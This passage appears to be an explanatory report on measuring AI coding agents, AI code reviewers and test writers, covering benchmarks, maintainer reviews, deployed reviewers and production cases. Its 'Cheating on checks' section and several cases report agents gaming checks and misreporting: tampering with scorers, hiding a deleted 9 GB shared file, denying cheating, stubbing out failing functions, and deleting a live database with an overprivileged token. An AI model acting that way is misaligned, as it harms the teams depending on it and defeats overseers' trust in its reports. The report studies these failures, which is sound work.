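An average score is more informative for work that an agent can safely retry. If an agent misconfigures a test environment, it can delete the environment and start again, but a failed release may already have affected customers. Canary releases and quick rollbacks reduce this risk. If they caught nine out of ten bad releases, an agent with a 95% success rate would cause harm in 0.5% of its releases, and would have about a 90% chance of completing twenty releases without harm. But these safeguards would not catch every kind of failure, as the shop's index build showed.

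An average repair rate also doesn't show whether an agent's success is consistent. Suppose one agent always repairs half of all types of failure and never repairs the other half, while a second has an even chance of repairing any failure. Both average 50%. If each type of failure occurs five times, the first agent makes all five repairs for half of the types, and the second does so for about 3%. Fu and colleagues estimated this kind of repeated success from each model's pass rate on each task.

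| Model | Average success | Three out of three | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
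| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% | 3.9% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts on three tasks and in none on four. Its score for five successes out of five is 32.8%, but it would be about 7% if the agent had the same chance of success on every task. A team could therefore benefit from an agent with a modest average by giving it only the kinds of failure that it repairs reliably. Repeated-run scores can also change a ranking. GPT-6 Sol has a higher average than GPT-5.6 Sol but a lower score for five out of five, though with only 20 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

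An agent can solve a similar number of tasks in each run without reliably solving the same ones. Tang and colleagues ran Claude Code five times on 50 tasks. It solved between 8 and 11 tasks in each run, and 13 at least once. The number it solved in all five runs could therefore be anywhere from zero to eight.

Very high reliability also takes many trials to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand releases, a tester would need about 3,000 releases with no failures, as many attempts as Fu and colleagues made with all ten models combined.

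### What a sandbox leaves out

Real traffic is heavier and less regular than benchmark traffic. *Incident-Arena* generates artificial traffic and runs each application, including its databases, on a single machine with 32 GB of memory. A test database rarely holds enough data to expose a problem like the shop's index build.

Teams within a company also often share infrastructure. A change to one database or network setting can affect services that the agent has never seen, and the owners of those services may be making changes at the same time. The disturbances in *SREGym* imitate only part of this. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents went beyond the permitted scope more often on deployment and traffic tasks (59.8%) than on release pipeline tasks (16.0%). The researchers say this is because deployment and traffic settings affect more than the component the user named.

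Every mistake in a sandbox is also reversible, because researchers rebuild the environment after each run. An agent that deletes a database there has failed one task, whereas companies have lost real data this way. In a benchmark's success rate, the deletion counts the same as a failed attempt that changed nothing.

Other omissions can make agents look worse than they would be at work. Ji and colleagues point out that companies often require approval for risky actions, and that real operators have background knowledge that helps them identify the right target. An agent with access to colleagues and internal documents might guess less often, but it would still lack facts that nobody has written down, such as which old server the accountants still use at the end of each month. Benchmark designers can withhold such a fact from an agent only if they know it themselves, so a sandbox can't show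 how often the success of a real repair depends on unrecorded knowledge.

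## Experiments with maintainers, AI reviewers and AI testers

In a blinded experiment, maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published this result in March 2026. In experiments of this kind, researchers have a different judge assess the same work, or they change one step of the process and keep the rest the same. These experiments can reveal more about causes than a benchmark score does, but most are small.

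### Maintainers and code that passes tests

METR paid four active maintainers to review 296 of the pull requests that five models had written for tasks in the human-checked part of SWE-bench. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the reviewed pull requests covered 95 issues. Two of the maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They decided whether to merge each change or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change, though the style may sometimes have revealed this.

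The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is ready to merge, which is also a problem for benchmarks that treat one reviewer's opinion as the right answer. METR divided each model's merge rate by the 68% baseline, so a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

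After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR's counts imply that about 56% of all attempts passed the tests, while the maintainers would have merged a little over 20%, or a little over 30% after adjustment. METR counted attempts that failed the tests as rejected without review, which seems reasonable because maintainers who looked at failed attempts on 27 issues found a valid fix for only one.

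The adjustment is rough because it assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI-written changes as often as they rejected the human-written ones, and that they never accept a bad change. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the true share of mergeable AI changes is lower than the adjusted figure.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many had only quality problems, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without solving the issue. Opus 4 had nearly the same merge rate as 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in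 that area. Written project rules might remove many of the quality complaints. The functional failures are more worrying because the tests were supposed to catch them.

METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. Other conditions favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests and METR deleted leftover debugging files before the review. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that human review catches a lot that tests miss in first drafts. But no AI reviewer looked at the same changes, so nobody knows how many of the maintainers' objections an agent could have raised.

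### A trend drawn from five models

METR also found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores. If that is right, models are improving faster at passing tests than at satisfying reviewers, which would be evidence against the gap closing by itself. But METR calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve.

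The result also depends on which models and repositories are included. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Merge rates lagged the automated scores by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest, but rose faster than those scores on scikit-learn.

Even a real difference in percentage points would be easy to misread, because the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate can grow without models getting worse at turning passing code into mergeable code. Suppose maintainers always merge half of the changes that pass the tests. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

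METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model, in order of release | Time horizon, automated tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
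| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time horizons estimated by the maintainers' standard vary erratically, and METR is confident only that they are much lower. The tasks in SWE-bench don't vary much in length, so some of these horizons fall outside the range the data cover well.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further than METR and argues that merge rates did not improve at all from early 2025. It compares three descriptions of the five models' merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant. It fits each description to four of the models and then uses it to predict the fifth. The constant predicted best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

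These errors are close. Their square roots give typical misses of about 11 percentage points for the line and 10 for the constant. With so few data points, this method tends to favour the simplest description, because a line through four of them can badly mispredict the fifth. Each merge rate is also uncertain. For a model whose changes maintainers accept 30% of the time, a sample of 95 tasks gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or 7 after METR's adjustment. That noise could easily hide a real improvement of 10 percentage points between two models. The reanalysis is a good reason not to read steady progress into METR's chart, but it can't show that progress had stopped.

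The choice of models makes the trend even harder to judge. The five models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025 and include both flagship and cheaper models from two companies. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model newer than Sonnet 4.5, and several generations have followed since. To settle the question, maintainers would have to review the newer models' changes under the same conditions, ideally giving the models a chance to revise them.

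### Adding a reviewer from another company

If people catch faults that tests miss, a second AI model might catch some of them too. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 12 old GitHub issues from five projects. One model wrote a change, a model from another company reviewed it, and the first model then decided which criticisms to accept and could revise its work. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as writer and reviewer, and each arrangement ran twice per issue. Hidden tests scored the change before and after the review.

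The review changed no outcome in the 40 runs that finished, out of 48 planned. Four passed the tests both before and after review, and 36 failed both times.

The review had little chance to help, for several reasons. For nine of the issues, the models received only the title, because someone had edited the description after the original fix and the new text might have revealed the answer. All 30 finished runs on these issues failed. A reviewer can't easily spot a missing requirement that neither model was given. The reviewer also had a single turn and no tools, so it could not open other files or run the code. The writer could produce at most 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) per request. Current agents solve most issues of this general kind under ordinary conditions, so these restrictions probably explain the 10% pass rate better than the models' abilities do.

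The sample is also too small to rule out a useful effect. If review could rescue failed changes on one issue in five, a random sample of 12 issues would still contain no such issue about 7% of the time. If only the three issues with full descriptions offered a realistic chance, that figure would rise to about 50%. The evidence against harm is even weaker. If review spoiled 40% of correct changes, all four correct changes would still survive about 13% of the time. Another five runs broke down during the review stage, and the software did not save their earlier test results.

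Hidden tests would also miss some benefits of review. A reviewer who got the writer to follow the project's conventions would have resolved many of the objections that METR's maintainers raised, without changing the test result. Shakhabov draws a similarly narrow conclusion and does not claim that AI review is useless.

### Showing a test writer what it missed

Feedback had a much clearer effect on test writing. Otterson's July 2026 study, which compared critics from different providers, also measured how much having a critic helps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first tests for a piece of Python code. A second instance of the model, acting as the critic, received a list of the mutants those tests had missed, with the exact change in each, and wrote more tests. The cycle stopped after four rounds, or after two in a row that caught no new mutants.

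On average, the critic caught 78% of the mutants that the first tests had missed (95% interval 59% to 94%). Otterson publicly registered the design before running the experiment, and repeated it five times on each of four projects. Every comparison started from one saved set of first tests. This matters because the same model's first attempts caught anywhere from 50 to 168 mutants on a single project.

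In an earlier round without this control, single attempts caught 192 of 303 mutants across four projects, and separate attempts followed by a critic caught 297. The total model cost rose from about $0.42 to $2.42.

The result suggests that much of the weakness seen in test-writing benchmarks is temporary, since a current model overcomes it when a simple program lists the gaps. However, the critic's advantage may come partly from extra attempts. The comparison group got none, so the experiment can't separate the value of the list from the value of trying again. The critic also can't do harm by this measure, because the design only lets it add tests.

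The method can also preserve existing bugs. Otterson's program kept a new test only if it passed on the original code. It would therefore throw out any test that exposed the shop's mistake about sale items, and it might keep one that passes only if the mistake remains.

### Models as judges of their own work

An agent that checks its own output needs to recognize when the output is poor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested this on tasks from its staff's work, such as analysing data, designing charts and planning research. Employees grade the results by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task.

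In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models often settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff considered better.

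An example from the previous round shows how a failure to check can spoil otherwise competent work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up contained all the information it needed to notice the mistake.

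Models in that round did better at clearly defined tasks, including coding, than at tasks requiring judgement. Epoch had also dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. So models can cross the threshold on particular tasks while their average remains well below it.

Models' preference for their own work is a more specific problem for code review, because a model that overrates its own output will tend to approve its own pull requests. Better models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output and were sometimes more so. If the same holds for code, the remedy is to let something other than a model decide, as in Otterson's experiment, where a test runner determined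 whether each mutant was caught.

Epoch's results apply only partly to software. Charts and research plans have no tests, and employees who grade work against their own house style may favour people who already know it. The comparison is stronger than most benchmarks in one respect, because its human standard comes from people who do the job.

### Cheating on checks

An agent can also pass a check by cheating, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or by reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In the retry formula, cheating raises f, the share of wrong work that gets through. If every capable model cheated whenever it could, automated checks would become less trustworthy as agents took on more work.

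However, models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to the tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

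All the models faced the same scenarios, so the nearly eightyfold difference must come from the models and how their developers trained them. Rates also differ between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. This is good evidence that present training methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating. The exact ranking is less certain. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

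Even a low rate of cheating can matter over many runs. In 1,000 runs with similar opportunities to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra would be expected to cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. Rates also depend on the kind of task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported in July that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard.

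An agent's behavior can depend as much on what it sees of other agents' work as on which model it runs on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 pre-registered experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too.

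Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. The habit also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no submissions. A model's low score when it works alone, as in Gray Swan's test, may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a large team of agents. In such a team, a reviewer that catches a cheat would also need to hide it from the other agents.

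## Records of AI reviewers and testers in daily use

Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of their AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. Open-source developers rejected 56% of the CodeRabbit AI reviewer's comments that they replied to. Much of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Records from daily use cover far more code than any experiment, but they rarely show which defects a reviewer missed. The best exception comes from the Linux kernel, where an AI reviewer found about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers had missed.

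### How a deployed reviewer works

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a code reviewer that the company released in March 2026 after months of internal use. When someone opens a pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel, with more agents assigned to larger changes. The agents then check each suspected bug, discard the ones that seem mistaken and rank the rest by severity. The developer receives one summary and a comment on each affected line. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25.

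In the shop's pull request, one agent might trace the price calculation while two others notice that the index build will block the orders table. The system would check that claim, merge the two reports and list the problem first.

The checking step can greatly improve precision with only a small loss of recall. Suppose the search finds 60 of 100 defects and raises 140 false alarms, a precision of 30%. If the check keeps 90% of the real defects and 5% of the false alarms, 54 defects and 7 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 89%, and recall falls from 60% to 54%. But the check has to be good at rejecting false alarms. Claude Opus 5 caught only 11.5% of the invalid comments in CRJudgeBench. At that rate, about 124 of the 140 false alarms would remain, and precision would stay at about 30%.

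### Two very different error rates

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the AI review tool. The tool found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. In one case, it warned that a one-line change would break authentication for a live service, and the engineer said they would not have noticed. A human still decides whether to approve each pull request. The rise in comments doesn't measure how many defects still reach users.

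Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit's comments in 239 open-source projects from September 2023 to September 2025. They classified 297 of the 31,073 replies by hand and the rest with GPT-5.1. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the other 7.3% with colleagues.

In 42% of rejections, the comment was valid but the developer did not want the change. One developer, for example, declined to add error handling to a prototype. Another 43% of rejected comments were false positives, where the problem did not exist, and the rest were redundant or outside the scope of the pull request. Of all the comments developers answered, they therefore dismissed about 24% as false positives.

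However, they answered fewer than one in ten of the 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit left on specific lines in these projects, and Lin and colleagues excluded the rest. The 7,570 false positives are 2.3% of all the comments. Anthropic's figure of just under 1% is probably also a share of all findings, including those on which engineers gave no verdict. If so, it should be compared with the 2.3%, and most of the apparent gap disappears.

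Neither 2.3% nor 24% measures CodeRabbit's true error rate, because developers can fix a real bug or ignore a bad comment without replying. They also have an extra reason to reply to bad comments, since CodeRabbit stores their corrections for use in later reviews. The classification may also have inflated the number of rejections. GPT-5.1 had to label a reply a rejection unless the developer agreed with the comment or called in a colleague, so a neutral question to the bot would count as a rejection.

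The tools and their users also differ. Anthropic's reviewer uses a lot of compute on each change and probably runs on newer models than those behind most of the CodeRabbit records. Its users work for the company that makes it, so they may be more forgiving. In DoorDash's benchmark, where staff settled disputes about individual findings, 80% of the best reviewer's comments were correct. Anthropic's figure is therefore not good evidence that its reviewer has a precision of 99%.

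A reviewer's acceptance rate is some evidence of its precision, since developers seldom change their code for a comment they believe is wrong, but it is almost no evidence of recall. A reviewer that pointed out only the shop's mistake with orders of exactly €100 would have an acceptance rate of 100%, despite missing the double discount and the index build. Similarly, nobody knows how many of the 46% of Anthropic's pull requests without substantive comments were free of defects. A company can also raise its tool's acceptance rate by having it report only the most obvious problems.

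### Reasons for CodeRabbit's mistakes

Lin and colleagues also examined why CodeRabbit reported problems that did not exist. In 43.4% of the false positives, it had misunderstood the code under review, which is a failure of skill. In another 43.0%, it had misunderstood how the wider system was supposed to work. For instance, it warned that a program might keep loading pages of results forever, and the developer replied that the server decides when there are no more pages. Only 10.3% of the false positives came from not seeing relevant code in other files.

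The share of CodeRabbit's answered comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point per month over the period. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell, and the share that were valid but unwanted rose. CodeRabbit seems to have improved faster at making valid comments than at making ones developers wanted.

A tool could also learn from past rejections which comments to withhold. Lin and colleagues trained small models to do this, and the best one predicted rejections with an F1 of 76%. If developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in the test sample, a filter that predicted rejection every time would have scored 72%, only four points lower.

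### AI reviews of AI-written code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents. In most of these cases, the same product had written and reviewed the code. Reviews started after a median of 4.7 minutes when the product was the same and 1.2 minutes when it was different.

The comment counts show no sign that AI reviewers are too lenient on code from their own product, which a model's preference for its own output could cause. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left about 60% more comments per pull request, on average, on their own product's code than on code from others. OpenAI's Codex left about the same number on both. But the two groups of pull requests were not otherwise comparable, and the number of comments doesn't show whether the comments were correct.

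*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.02 million human-written and AI-written pull requests from before and after 207 projects adopted AI reviewers. It measured speed as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand changed lines. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, this time fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 once agents took part. In projects that had used few AI reviewers before quickly adopting agents, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers showed no significant change.

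Part of this gain may arise because Zhong and colleagues measured speed in days per thousand lines changed. By that measure, a 2,000-line change that takes four days (two days per thousand lines) counts as faster than a 200-line change that takes one day (five days per thousand lines). In the two groups that became faster, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, which would make those reviews look quicker. Less human scrutiny may also explain some of the gain. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents typically summarized the change and a person added one short comment. In one example, the person could not reproduce the bug but thought the fix looked reasonable, and the project merged it.

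The study found no matching improvement in quality, but it measured warning signs in the review process rather than defects. At least one warning sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, which is counted when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will show this sign, however good the reviews are. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI reviewers lower quality, and it can't show that the faster decisions were safe.

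Some evidence also suggests that people's comments have more effect. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that related code changes followed human reviews of human-written code more often than they followed review conversations involving AI agents. As with CodeRabbit, this measures how developers responded, not how many defects each kind of reviewer found.

### Instructions for coding agents

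Many projects now contain files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents what commands to run and what rules to follow. An error in such a file can affect everything an agent later does in the project, but a compiler or test suite won't detect it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that added or changed these files. In 72% of them, no reviewer made a substantive comment on the instructions.

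Where people did comment, they mostly raised different problems from the AI reviewers. Missing information accounted for 24.6% of the problems that people raised and 5.4% of those that AI reviewers raised. Formatting and structure accounted for 2.8% of the problems from people and 19.0% of those from AI reviewers. People also questioned whether a rule was true, out of date or needed at all. In one project, a person noticed that the instructions mentioned a directory that did not exist. A person and an AI both reviewed 139 pull requests with AI-written instructions, and in 109 of these the person raised a substantive problem that the AI had missed.

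Yang and colleagues then ran three agents on 446 of the pull requests, with access to the full repositories. Of the 1,912 problems that human reviewers had raised, Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro found 3.9%. Together they found 6.9%. Where the outcome was known, pull request authors had acted on 71% of the problems that all three agents missed.

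The paper calls this blindness structural and attributes it to the task rather than to any one model, but its results point to several causes. Judging whether a project's maintainers want a particular rule can require knowledge that only they have, while an agent with the repository can use one command to check whether a directory exists. Yet all three agents missed all 38 cases of invented content. The reviews used the products' ordinary review functions, which are designed mainly for code, and 32% of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters long. In several cases, an agent loaded the file it was reviewing as its own instructions and obeyed them, a problem developers can fix by changing the software around the model.

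The comparison may also be unfair to the agents in places. Two agents called Java 25 the latest version with long-term support, which Yang and colleagues say they invented. Java 25 has had long-term support since September 2025, so the agents were probably judging an older change by newer facts. The comparison also lacks a score for a second person reviewing the same files, who would surely not have raised all 1,912 problems either.

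### The Linux kernel

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists for review. In March 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced Sashiko, an AI reviewer that would read every patch sent to the main list and several others. The project's page compares it to a team of specialists who each check a patch for different kinds of problems, from architecture and security to errors in code that runs concurrently.

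Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" line that names the earlier change responsible for it, so that change can be reviewed again. Sashiko, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of the bugs. Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 because, as in CR-Bench-v2, the test used only bugs that had got past human review. The result therefore shows that AI review can catch many defects that human review misses, but not that Sashiko is a better reviewer than a person. Gushchin did not filter out bugs that are nearly impossible to see in the code, such as some performance problems, so even a perfect reviewer would score below 100%.

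The detection rate had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the rise to better models, a better review procedure and better prompts for particular parts of the kernel. Such a rise is what one would expect if the gap were temporary. However, the system's own developer made the measurement, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate.

Kernel developers disagree about how much those false alarms matter. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether to require Sashiko reviews of memory-management code. Andrew Morton, who wanted to require them, cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that found a bug, not the share of comments that were correct. If every review had five comments, and only one comment in each successful review was correct, only 12% of all comments would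 be correct.

Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of useless noise and objected to Sashiko issuing the formal statement that kernel reviewers use to vouch for a patch. Kozlowski held that a tool cannot make that statement, however good its comments are. Tso (2026) replied by comparing Sashiko to an automated testing service from Intel that kernel developers had welcomed because it was useful and raised few false alarms. The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had decided to treat Sashiko the same way.

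### Reports that come with a demonstration

Only 21.2% of review emails from the AI reviewer Sashiko get a reply, according to *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an evaluation that found mistakes in 16 of 48 review discussions. To check whether a reported bug is real, a maintainer may have to build a special version of the kernel and write a program that triggers the bug. The paper's system of agents, ReproCue, tries to do this automatically. It learns from old bugs which steps each part of the kernel requires, then adjusts both the program and the kernel's settings until the bug appears.

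ReproCue produced a demonstration for 49 of 100 recent Sashiko reports, compared with 10 for an earlier agent. Maintainers confirmed 34 of the 49 (69.4%), but had confirmed only 9.3% of Sashiko's reports when these contained just a written explanation. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a bug that a program can trigger is more likely to be real. But if the 100 reports were typical, at least a third of Sashiko's reports describe real bugs, several times the share maintainers had confirmed from text alone. So a low confirmation rate can reflect a lack of time to investigate as well as bad reports.

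In one case, an AI warned that a patch could crash the kernel because it moved an operation out of a loop, so the operation would run even when the loop had nothing to process. Maintainers doubted the warning until someone produced a program that caused the crash. The discussion took about 50 hours, and ReproCue later produced its own demonstration of the crash in about one hour.

Human attention is scarce for ordinary patches too. Wu and colleagues report that 55% of kernel patches received no response over the past year, so the realistic alternative to an AI review of those patches may be no review. But human reviewers do more than find bugs. *Learning From Developers* (2026), which analyzed ten years of kernel discussions, found that 51.8% of human feedback concerned design and style, which Gushchin's test does not cover.

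### Searching existing code for vulnerabilities

AI reviewers can also search code that a project merged long ago. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla had rated 14 of them high-severity. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People had reviewed and tested both programs for many years, so these findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI generally can't find defects by reading code.

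Searching for vulnerabilities, like auditing a test suite, is useful even if it finds only some of the flaws, and a crash can often confirm a finding. But the number found, like an acceptance rate, doesn't show how many vulnerabilities remain.

Unchecked reports can do more harm than good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026, after a flood of poor ones, many of them written with AI. The Firefox work differed partly because Anthropic's researchers confirmed findings before passing them on, while many of the people writing to curl left the checking to its maintainers.

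### Test generation at Meta

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster et al., 2025) describes how Meta uses mutants, which are versions of code with deliberately inserted faults, to decide which tests a model should write. An engineer describes a kind of fault to guard against, such as a leak of private data. A model inserts faults of that kind into existing code, and the system discards mutants that behave just like the original. The model then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant.

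The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code) in Meta's Android apps. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they assessed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, the system's focus in this trial, so acceptance is again a generous measure of success. Like Otterson's method, this one can't expose mistakes already in the code.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes tests that are meant to fail on a proposed change and so reveal a bug before the merge. However, a failure may only reflect a change in behaviour that the developer intended. For example, a test based on a shop's old code would expect an order of €120 to cost €120. If the new code applies a 10% discount and charges €108, the test fails, whether the order is an ordinary one, for which €108 is right, or one made up of sale items, for which it is wrong. Meta used fixed rules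 and AI judges to filter out likely false alarms, which cut the number of failures that people had to examine by 70%. Engineers then received 41 reports of suspected bugs and confirmed eight, four of which would have caused serious failures.

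## Case reports from production

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days, and the result now runs in widely used products. A few weeks earlier, another agent had deleted a small company's live database in nine seconds. Both outcomes depended heavily on factors outside the model. The Bun agents' code had to pass a very large test suite, while the other agent had found an access token with far more permissions than its task required.

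### The rewrite of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, about 535,000 lines of Zig, into Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and Bun's developers kept having to fix memory leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause such bugs. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic had an interest in a good result.

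The agents could write, commit and push code on a separate branch, but Sumner decided when to merge it. Up to 64 agents worked at once. They translated 1,448 files, fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. One agent wrote each change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. One reviewing agent saw only the diff and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. It noticed that the code, which had compiled without errors, would free memory that a library was still using.

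The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which runs more than 60,000 tests on Linux. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. Sumner merged the code after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on all six platforms. Sumner also checked the reviewing agents' work and read much of the Rust next to the original Zig, but the diff added more than a million lines.

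The agents needed supervision. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Agents that shared a copy of the code disrupted one another's work with careless version-control commands. New instructions solved both problems. Heavy tests also overloaded the machine, and instructions were not enough to prevent this. Sumner used the operating system to limit the tests' memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

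By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both updated the development server's records and checked the result. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves it out of the builds that users receive, so the feature worked in debugging builds and failed for users. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

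Nineteen regressions amount to one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. That is a low rate for such a fast rewrite, but it includes only the regressions found before the first stable release.

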